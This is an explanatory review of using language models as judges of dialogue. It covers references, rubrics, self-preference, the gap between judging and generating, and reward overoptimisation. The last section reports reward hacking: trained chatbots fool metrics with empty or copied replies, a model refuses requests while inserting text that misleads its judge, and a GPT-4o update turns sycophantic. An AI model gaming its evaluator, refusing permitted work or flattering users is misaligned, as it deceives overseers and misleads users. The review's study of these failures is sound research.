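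These results measure how well judges recognise faults that everyone would accept as faults. They don't show which judges best predict people's preferences between two faultless conversations. A human audit and a separate training experiment also found labelling errors among the most difficult pairs.

### Questions with one right answer

Most replies in open conversation are acceptable if they make sense, but a question such as where someone was born has one right answer, and a judge without a reference answer has to know it. In *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation about the film director Wim Wenders, who comes from Düsseldorf. ChatGPT gave a reply that named Munich 0.9 out of 1 for consistency, and one that named Stuttgart 0.85.

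They tested this on two datasets. The first contains Chinese conversations, half with open questions and half with questions that have one right answer. ChatGPT had to judge the replies to both without any supporting facts. The second consists of questions about videos, and here ChatGPT received a description of each video. Half of the replies were correct, and the researchers had made the other half false with small changes, such as adding "not". Three people rated the replies, with a kappa of 0.77 among them. The table shows correlations with their ratings, averaged over four qualities:

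| Type of question | ChatGPT, no reference | BLEU-3, with reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 0.138 | 0.081 |
| One right answer, no facts supplied | 0.082 | 0.898 |
| One right answer, facts supplied | 0.392 | 0.103 |

BLEU does well in the second row largely because the researchers picked wrong replies that shared as few words as possible with the reference. In the third row, the wrong replies share about as many words with the reference as the correct ones do, and BLEU is almost useless. ChatGPT did much better once it had the facts, but it still made striking mistakes, such as giving 0.9 for consistency to a reply that said there were seven people when the description mentioned only one man.

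A judge model from 2026 has far more factual knowledge than ChatGPT had in 2023 and may well identify Wenders's birthplace correctly. But someone has to give any judge the facts that general training can't provide, such as whether a particular shop is open tonight or what a user told a chatbot last week.

References can also help when the judge could have worked out the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including on questions it could solve when asked separately. The answers it was shown seem to have misled it. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures only to six, because it often copied the mistake into its own working. When it solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given that solution as a reference, it failed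 in three cases.

### Rubrics

A rubric is another way to give a judge knowledge. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, has an LLM judge decide whether a reply meets each criterion on a list. One criterion might require the reply to say when the patient needs emergency care. HealthBench compares the judge's decisions with those of physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same method, explains how it measures agreement.

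The measure is macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "met" and "not met", let TP be the number of times the judge correctly gives the label, FP the number of times it gives it wrongly and FN the number of times it fails to give it. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 values. Suppose physicians decide that a reply meets two of ten criteria, and a lazy judge marks all ten as unmet. It is right 80% of the time. But its F1 is 0.89 for "not met" and zero for "met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

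A judge's agreement with physicians means little without a measure of how well physicians agree with each other, since they also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. *LiveMedBench* (2026) therefore has two physicians and the judge grade the same 50 cases, and also calculates the macro-F1 between the physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its judge with the majority vote of three senior physicians on 159 replies. The judge passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' own values, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. This standard is lenient because the lower quartile of three physicians' values is close to the lowest value, and a less precise test produces a wider interval, which is more likely to include the average.

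A rubric like this makes the judge's job easier, because the physicians who wrote the criteria have already decided what a good reply should contain and the judge only has to check for it. Such a rubric works much like a reference reply that allows for different wordings. A general instruction to rate coherence from 1 to 3 gives the judge far less help.

A judge can also follow a rubric correctly and still misjudge models if the rubric leaves out what matters. In *ToolTurns*, the ranking of models by rubric score had a correlation of only 0.23 with their ranking by completed tasks.

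### Preference for a judge's own answers

An LLM judge may have to assess replies that it or a closely related model wrote. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did. For the first version of Claude, the difference was about 25%. GPT-3.5 didn't favor its own answers. The researchers had too little data to determine whether the judges were biased toward their own answers.

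Part of the difficulty is that a model can make the same mistake when writing a reply and when judging one. If a model has incorrectly learned that Wenders comes from Munich, it will say so in a reply and accept the claim as a judge, whichever model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers wrong answers from a model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

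Another solution is to keep the answer the same and change the judge, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does with answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. The judges didn't know who had written what, and they favoured answers from related models about as much as their own. When the researchers revealed the names, the effect became about 8% smaller. So recognising its own name can't be the main reason a judge prefers its own answers.

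A more likely reason is that judges favour text that resembles what they would have generated. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research linking self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that judges prefer text that is predictable to them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also supports this explanation. Its judges scored selections instead of generated text, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference then disappeared in blind tests, leaving a small effect in the opposite direction.

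Chae and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to selections labeled "self" and lower scores to those labeled "other", whether or not the labels were true. Seeing a model's name is different from reading that a selection is one's own, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the small effect of names in the medical test.

Deutsch and colleagues found that translation metrics are biased toward familiar text. The same bias could also lead a judge of dialogue to mark down replies that are better than its own.

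### The contribution of each kind of help

Reference answers made the clearest difference where there was one right answer, as in GPT-4's grading of mathematics. In open conversation the effect is smaller and harder to isolate. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) used a language model to score generated remarks in everyday conversations. It kept two criteria that compare a remark with what a person said next, and dropped intention and style, on which the model agreed poorly with human raters. But a judge that can accurately tell whether two remarks mean the same thing can still reject a good reply that differs from the reference.

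Human labels improved ADEM from useless to mediocre and taught DEB to reject misleading replies, but much of what each judge learned applied only to replies like those in its training set. LLM judges don't seem to have this limit, since they can judge replies from chatbots that didn't exist when they were trained. But they still rely on human labels. Zheng and colleagues point out that developers often train these models on human preferences, which may be why the models agree with people so well. Because these labels are part of the model's general training, nobody has to collect new ones for each judge.

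Evidence on rubrics is mixed. Physicians who write specific criteria do part of the judging in advance. But in the medical test of self-preference, removing the rubric did not weaken the bias, and the paper concludes that better rubrics are not an effective remedy. One team in the 2025 competition described what each score level meant and got an average correlation of 0.136, while the baseline got 0.168 with a plainer prompt. The two used different models, so this doesn't show that the descriptions lowered the correlation.

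Better general language ability explains most of the progress in automatic judges since ADEM. Judges improved as developers built them on better language models, and in the test with planted flaws, the choice of model made a very large difference even with the same task and criteria. This counts against the hypothesis if "hard" refers to data, because a developer who already has a strong language model can get a useful judge without new ratings. It doesn't if "hard" refers to understanding, because the most accurate judges of dialogue are the same kind of model that writes the best dialogue, and nobody had a comparably accurate general-purpose judge before such generators existed.

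## Whether one model judges better than it generates

Because the best judges of dialogue are also the best generators, a controlled comparison has to hold the model fixed and measure both abilities.

### A gap in story writing

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define such a measure for writing that has no answer key. Let Q(x, y) be the quality of a reply y to a prompt x, from 0 to 1. The model's ability to generate is the average quality of a single reply:

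G = average of Q(x, y), where y is one reply from the model

Its ability to judge is the average quality of the reply it picks from N of its own:

V(N) = average of Q(x, y*), where y* is the model's choice from N replies

The generation-verification gap is V(N) − G, and a model has such a gap if the difference is positive for some N.

In one experiment, two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters), each wrote N short stories for a prompt, compared every pair and kept the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, then compared the chosen stories with unselected ones. The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons even at N = 2. Their win rate rose steadily with N and was higher for the larger model at every N.

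GPT-5.2 supplied the ground truth, so the test shows only that the Qwen3 models' judgments of stories match GPT-5.2's more often than they would by chance. The gap would still appear if all of these models rated ornate prose highly and readers didn't.

### Why a gain from selection is weak evidence

Suppose readers confirmed the gain. It still wouldn't follow that judging is easier than generating. For N = 2, Motwani and colleagues prove that the gap is a product of two numbers:

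gap = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two of the model's replies. The other factor, ν, is the probability that the judge picks the better reply, minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. The table gives some invented cases in which the judge is equally accurate on every pair:

| Average difference (μ) | Judge picks the better reply | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
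| 0.20 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 0.020 |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.010 |

Any judge that does better than chance produces a gap. For example, if longer stories are slightly better on average, always picking the longer one produces a gap without any understanding of stories. Better-than-chance judges also produce a gap for larger N under the normal model that Reddy and Karmakar use.

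The size of the gap is also a poor measure of judging. In the table, the judge that is right 60% of the time gains twice as much as the perfect judge in the last row, which is paired with a generator whose replies are nearly equal in quality. Qwen3-8B may have gained more than Qwen3-4B because it judges better, because its stories vary more, or both.

A gap between how well a model judges and how well it generates shows that the model has some knowledge of quality that its single replies don't fully reflect. That is enough to make the gap useful for training.

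### Training a model on its own judgments

Motwani and colleagues used the gap between judging and generating to train Qwen3-4B. The model wrote eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs. Each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. At first the frozen copy judged stories only on whether they fitted the prompt. Every 100 training steps the researchers added a criterion, such as plot or dialogue, until there were 13, and the newest criterion always carried half the weight.

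Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained and the original model. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.548. This is better evidence than the selection test, because people judged the stories and every reward came from the small model's own judgments. But people also supplied the criteria, so the model didn't have to work out what makes a story good. The annotators also didn't compare selected stories with unselected ones, so the 70.5% isn't direct evidence about the selection test.

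The method also worked on the health conversations of HealthBench. The table shows the improvement in score over the original model, on the full benchmark and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated:

| Training method | Full benchmark | Validated subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| A separate rubric for each conversation | 13.5% | 10.5% |
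| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Criteria added gradually, pairwise comparisons | 14.6% | 25.4% |

The researchers drew on HealthBench's own rubrics to write the training criteria, so some of the physicians' knowledge reached the model that way.

These experiments also give evidence on whether comparing replies is easier than scoring them. On stories, replacing comparisons with absolute scores cut the trained model's win rate against the original from 73.9% to 55.7%, as judged by GPT-5.2. On HealthBench, it made little difference. Motwani and colleagues attribute this contrast to the criteria, since whether a reply lists all the side effects is easy to score on its own, while whether a plot has a clear structure is a matter of degree. Much of what people want from a conversation is more like plot structure in this respect.

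Training with a fixed rubric raised the reward almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model fluctuated without consistent improvement. Training on one criterion at a time kept improving the stories on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. A judge that can pick the better of two stories before training may therefore lose this ability as the generator changes.

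### Earlier results in the other direction

Several studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models were surprisingly bad at judging. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, three of them dialogue. The models wrote a response, which people marked as correct or incorrect, and then had to pick the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at picking, and on seven of those, both models did.

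The claim is about models relative to people. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 wrote correct responses more often than it picked them. Those two percentages aren't comparable, because any acceptable response counts when GPT-4 writes one, but when it picks, it has to find the one that the dataset counts as right.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended heavily on what the wrong options were. When it had to pick the right summary of a news article, it chose correctly every time if the other summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People did consistently well in both cases.

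Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, measured almost the same quantity as Motwani and colleagues. A model wrote several answers and picked the one it judged best, and the researchers compared its pick with a random answer from the same set. In 54 of 56 tests, the pick was not reliably better. On MT-Bench, the set of two-part questions on which GPT-4 had agreed so well with human voters, GPT-4 scored the answers on a ten-point scale, and the model's picks averaged 0.06 points lower than random answers.

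The formula for the gap suggests that some of these tests had little chance of showing a gain. GPT-4 Turbo solved 93.6% of the school mathematics problems in one attempt, so a perfect judge could have added at most 6.4 points, and its judging added 0.7. MT-Bench has only 160 items, too few to detect a small improvement, so the instruction-tuned Llama-3 70B's rise from 8.60 to 8.79 could be chance. Stronger models did tend to gain more. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers to trivia questions with answers to other questions, models became much more accurate at choosing an answer than at generating one.

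In a smaller test on dialogue itself, models criticised and rewrote their own replies, then compared the two versions. They preferred the rewritten reply 52.4% of the time, so either the rewriting hardly helped or it helped and the models couldn't tell.

Motwani and colleagues used newer models and longer texts than Jiang and colleagues, and had the model make pairwise comparisons rather than choose from a list. Any of these differences could explain why only one team found a gap. The older results are therefore a poor guide to current models, but they do show that a model that can write a good answer won't necessarily recognise one.

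### Better writers and better judges

Many studies test instead whether models that generate better also judge better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that the two abilities correlate at 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for code. But as *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) points out, this kind of consistency is about how models rank against each other. A model could rank first at both tasks and still be much worse at one than at the other.

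*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared answering and judging question by question. Eleven models answered questions from 21 tasks, including role play and creative writing, and then judged other models' answers to the same questions. Again, models that answered better judged better overall. Every model also judged far better on questions it had answered correctly, so the link at first seemed to hold within each model too.

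Lin and colleagues found that a judge's success on a question was only weakly connected with its ability to answer that question, once they controlled for whether the answer under review was right. The connection looked stronger without this control because questions the judge could answer were usually ones the other model had also answered correctly, and the judges were too ready to call an answer correct. On the writing task, the judges accepted 23 to 36 percentage points more answers than they should have.

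Showing the judge its own answer first raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. This makes sense for a question with one right answer. In conversation, the judge's own answer would have the same weakness as any single reference reply, because good replies can differ from it.

### Difficulty and the strength of the generator

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain some of the disagreement by separating the ability to accept correct answers from the ability to reject wrong ones. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

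Problem difficulty mainly affected how well judges recognized correct answers. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on harder problems they more often rejected a correct answer because their own was wrong. In the hard group, the judge's own answer was wrong in 39% of false rejections.

The strength of the generator mainly affected how often the judge rejected wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves and make other obvious mistakes, whereas strong models often make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason soundly from there.

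Better solvers were most consistently better judges on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems they were hardly better, and judging accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

As a result, selection helps weaker generators most. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between the two models shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. Motwani and colleagues found the larger gain for Qwen3-8B, but the results don't conflict, because in their case the judge grew along with the generator.

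All these problems have one right answer. If the pattern also holds for conversation, a judge that works well on today's chatbots will miss more of the faults in later ones, which are the faults a developer most needs to find.

### Learning to recognise before learning to recall

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) argues that the generation-verification gap is at least three gaps. The *factual* gap is between recalling a name and recognising it. The *computational* gap is between finding a solution and checking it, as in a sudoku. The *aesthetic* gap is between writing something beautiful and seeing that it is beautiful. One conversation can involve all three: whether the Turing film is out yet, whether there is time to eat before it starts, and whether a joke about it is funny.

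Researchers studied the gap between judging and generating facts by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The training data stated these facts plainly but included no questions about them. The models consistently learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could answer the corresponding questions. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to answer much faster than the ability to judge.

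This is direct evidence about the first sense of "hard", how much data a task takes to learn. When trained on the same sentences, a model can usefully judge a fact before it can usefully state it. The gap usually closed with more training, so it applies to facts that the model has seen only a few times.

When a fact changed, the models instead generated better than they judged. After training on a new answer, they gave only that answer, but as judges they accepted the old one too. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A chatbot could therefore correctly say that a shop has moved but still approve a reply that gives the old address.

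Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, an average of 84%. Guessing accounts for part of the difference, because a guess is right half the time when judging a score but almost never when producing one. A judge that recalled 68% of the scores and guessed on the rest would also reach 84%. That 68% is still well above 50%, although a judge can reject some false scores by recalling only who won.

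The aesthetic gap matters more for most replies in open conversation, and it is the hardest of the three to study. Davidson and colleagues note that aesthetic judgments are hard to measure objectively and hard to trace to particular training data.

### Judging one reply and listing all good ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compare judging with a more demanding kind of generation. They showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model judged each word separately, and in the other it listed all the words that satisfied the rule. These are the F1 scores for the Qwen2.5 models:

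| Parameters | Judging | Listing | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The models had to answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, its gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01. The models that listed badly could write the rule almost perfectly as a short computer program, but they couldn't produce the whole set in one go.

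No short rule defines a good reply, so writing tests for computer programs is a closer comparison. To write them, a model has to work out from a description what every correct program should do. Qwen2.5 models judged programs with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90, but the tests they wrote passed only 19% to 42% of correct programs. Reasoning narrowed this gap for one Claude Opus model but didn't help GPT-5.1.

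A chatbot needs one good reply, not all of them, so these results don't show that generating dialogue is harder than judging it. They do matter when a model writes the reference replies or the rubric, because it will probably leave out good replies and a reviewer may not notice. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer lists, models found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones.

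Models are much better at applying existing criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the best model reached a balanced accuracy of 89.4% on coding tasks, while people averaged 90.5%.

### A fairer test for conversation

None of these studies has people assess both a model's replies in conversation and its ability to choose among them. A test could use real conversations, each cut off before a reply. The model would write eight replies to each and choose the best, and people who don't know where the replies came from would rate all eight.

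The model's choice should then be compared with other replies. Suppose a random reply averages 3.4 out of 5, the longest reply 3.6, the model's choice 3.7 and the reply people like best 4.0. The model achieves half of the possible gain over a random reply, but picking the longest reply achieves a third. To keep lucky ratings from inflating the 4.0, half of the raters should pick the favourite and the other half should score it.

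This would measure how well the model judges, but "half of the possible gain" and "3.4 out of 5" aren't on the same scale. One way to compare them, following the logic of West and colleagues, is to have a second group of people write their own replies to the same conversations and also choose among the model's eight. If the model wrote better replies than 80% of these people but chose better than only 50%, judging would be its weaker skill by human standards. The opposite result would support the view that judging is easier, at least for that model.

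The details of the comparison could easily bias the result. The model should get the same time to reason in both tasks, and it should judge without a rubric or reference reply, because a generator has neither. It should also judge replies from other models, including stronger ones, since Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's success depends heavily on which model's mistakes it has to catch.

No language model should be used as the standard, because judges can favour related models as well as themselves. In *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark for creative writing that mixes languages, a GPT judge's scores were compared with the consensus of three people. Relative to that consensus, the judge scored writing by other GPT models about half a point higher than writing by unrelated models.

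People will disagree about many of the replies, and even an excellent judge can gain little on those. Ten raters per reply would make the average ratings fairly stable. For 200 conversations with eight replies each, that means 16,000 ratings, plus more for the replies from other models and from people.

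## What happens when a system is trained to please its judge

A judge that ranks today's chatbots correctly is good enough for a leaderboard. But if a developer trains a chatbot on the judge's scores, the chatbot's replies will change until they score well, and the judge must score those new replies correctly too. The fixed rubric that Motwani and colleagues used in training did not meet this standard.

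### Two standards for a judge

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) formally defines a correlated proxy as a score that correlates positively with true quality over the outputs of some starting system. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for that score ends up with lower true quality than the starting system. The first definition covers only the starting system's outputs, so a judge can satisfy it and still fail when a system is optimised for its scores.

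Suppose a judge scores every reply correctly except one piece of nonsense, which it gives the top score. The chatbot produces this nonsense once in ten million replies. A test on 10,000 replies has a 99.9% chance of missing it, so the judge will look perfect. But if the nonsense comes up even once during training, the top score will make it more probable, and the chatbot may end up saying nothing else.

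A judge can withstand unlimited optimisation only if, in every conversation, the reply it ranks highest out of all possible replies is a good one. The rest of its ranking can be wrong. A judge that gave one good reply a 5 and every other reply a 1 would be poor at ranking chatbots but safe to train on. However, it would already determine a good reply in every conversation, which is what a generator needs. Generating would then only require a search for that reply, as when Deutsch and colleagues turned translation metrics into translators. If "hard" refers to understanding, the hypothesis is therefore much more plausible for this kind of judge than for one that only ranks existing systems.

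### AutoJudge

Deriu and Cieliebak (2019), in *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, used one judge both to evaluate dialogue systems and to improve them. They had five systems each talk to itself for ten turns, starting from the same 100 Twitter contexts. Three crowd workers rated each of the 5,000 turns from 1 to 5. The workers often disagreed, with a median pairwise correlation of 0.40.

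The judge, AutoJudge, learned to predict these ratings. It works like ADEM and uses the same chatbot encoder, but it doesn't need a reference reply. AutoJudge's scores had a correlation of 0.573 with the human ratings on new conversations and 0.544 on systems left out of its training data, a much smaller drop than ADEM's. In three sample conversations from the paper, the human ratings start at 5 and mostly fall towards 1, so a judge could agree fairly well with the human ratings just by learning that these conversations get worse.

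AutoJudge was also useful for reranking. When it picked the best of the five systems' replies at each turn, people rated the resulting conversations 3.47 on average, compared with 3.31 for the best single system and 2.02 for the worst.

Deriu and Cieliebak then used AutoJudge's scores for reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to produce replies like those that scored well. The total score rose from 21.74 to 37.41 over 80 training episodes, but the conversations became incoherent, and eventually every reply was empty.

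Their explanation is that AutoJudge had never seen such replies. The five systems made many mistakes, but they had all finished training, and their bad replies were unlike those a system tries out during reinforcement learning. Adding artificial bad replies to AutoJudge's training data lowered its correlation to 0.50 and did not help the reinforcement learning, and changing the learning algorithm did not help either.

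### Replies that fool trained metrics

Other metrics failed in the same way as AutoJudge. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) trained the chatbot Blenderbot to maximise its score on each of six reference-free metrics. Sai and colleagues had already used altered replies to expose weaknesses in ADEM, but in this study the metrics' weaknesses emerged through training alone.

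Blenderbot usually settled on one of three strategies. It gave the same reply to everything, copied what the other speaker had said, or filled a fixed template with words from the conversation. The table shows the results on conversations between people who had each been given a short character description. The first column of figures is the metric's correlation with human ratings, and the others are average scores from the metric:

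| Metric | Correlation with people | Human replies | Strategy found by training | Plain copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USR, retrieval version | 0.605 | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.925 |
| USR, combined version | 0.585 | 7.512 | 7.542 | 8.933 |
| MAUDE | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.898 |
| USR, language-model version | 0.303 | 0.267 | 0.852 | 0.794 |
| BlenderLM | 0.266 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.223 |
| ATT | −0.099 | 0.002 | 0.813 | 0.0001 |

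The two metrics that agreed best with people still scored a worthless strategy above human replies. For example, in a conversation about tea and museum tours, the retrieval version of USR gave 0.9997 to a reply that begins "I love to be a musician. I love music." Deriu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of ten training runs, so their results show that such replies exist, but not how often training produces them.

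*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) argues that optimising a system directly on a trained metric trains it only to fool that metric. A metric with millions of adjustable parameters is probably easier to fool than BLEU, which is known to be fairly robust to such exploitation.

### How quality rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of replies changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human ratings for this would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. Smaller reward models learned to predict its preferences. The researchers then optimised replies for a small model's score, called the *proxy* score, and used the large model's *gold* score as the measure of true quality.

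They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised generator and the original. For best-of-N selection, this divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score R is 0 on average for the original generator and has a standard deviation of 1. It followed these curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

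Here α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts the rise. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

| Replies drawn (N) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

After about 24 million draws, the chosen reply would be no better than a random one, even though its proxy score would be higher than ever. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

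Random errors alone can't produce this decline under the normal model. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten replies by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer, so the gold model was also an imperfect substitute for human judges.

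Larger proxies reached higher peaks. But proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and going through the same comparisons four times didn't help. Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that describes reinforcement learning also fits this method, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

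#### The price of a higher peak

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much the peak rises with more labels. They prove that in a simplified model

gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the largest divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. Once K is large enough, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling what 1,000 comparisons achieve would take a trillion.

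The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about replies outside it, which is too pessimistic for a neural network that generalises. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model in place of people, and the predicted shape still fitted well. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, but log M explained almost as much, 99.0%.

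### Larger judges and judges that reason

A better judge may withstand more optimisation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, with a language model as judge and no answer key. The table shows results for a generator with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps:

| Judge's parameters | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
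| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge did the least harm, but it didn't make the generator better at mathematics. The judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, for instance. Training on the correct answers didn't clearly help this generator either. It raised a larger generator's accuracy by about five percentage points, whereas no judge produced a clear gain. Across model families, a judge's size also doesn't reliably predict how readily it will come to accept wrong answers. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up between 0.37 and 0.85 on a scale where 0 means that a judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start and 1 means that it accepts all of them.

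*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended requests, which are closer to conversation. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold scores, and smaller judges learned to match them. Every judge that scored without reasoning first led to over-optimisation. Larger judges of this kind delayed it and allowed the gold score to peak higher, as in the 2022 results.

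When the judge reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose throughout training. But when the researchers read 100 replies from one of the trained models, they found that it consistently refused requests and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. Changing the gold judge's instructions didn't stop the trick from working. It also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, where the 8-billion-parameter model beat the baseline in about 90% of creative writing comparisons, more often than Gemini 2.5 did. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

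Testing the judges on existing replies did little to predict how training on them would turn out. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.86 with the gold judge, and a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion had 0.88, yet training on them had very different results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the system trained on it, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce stronger systems. Accuracy still has some relevance, since Wang found that judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start tended to hold up better. But the usual evidence that a dialogue judge is good, which is a high correlation with human judgments of existing replies, doesn't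 show that the judge is safe to train on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT, a chatbot with a very large number of users. An update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

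OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, as did A/B tests in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI went with the positive signals from users over the testers' impressions and released the update.

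OpenAI began the release on April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

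This is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no figures separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. But part of the reward came directly from people, so even a judge that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would have rewarded the same flattery.

### Remedies and their cost in human labels

Developers can collect labels on the system's new replies and retrain the judge. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new judge, adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. Four rounds add 1.39βd, and four more add another 0.69βd but require as many new labels as the first four.

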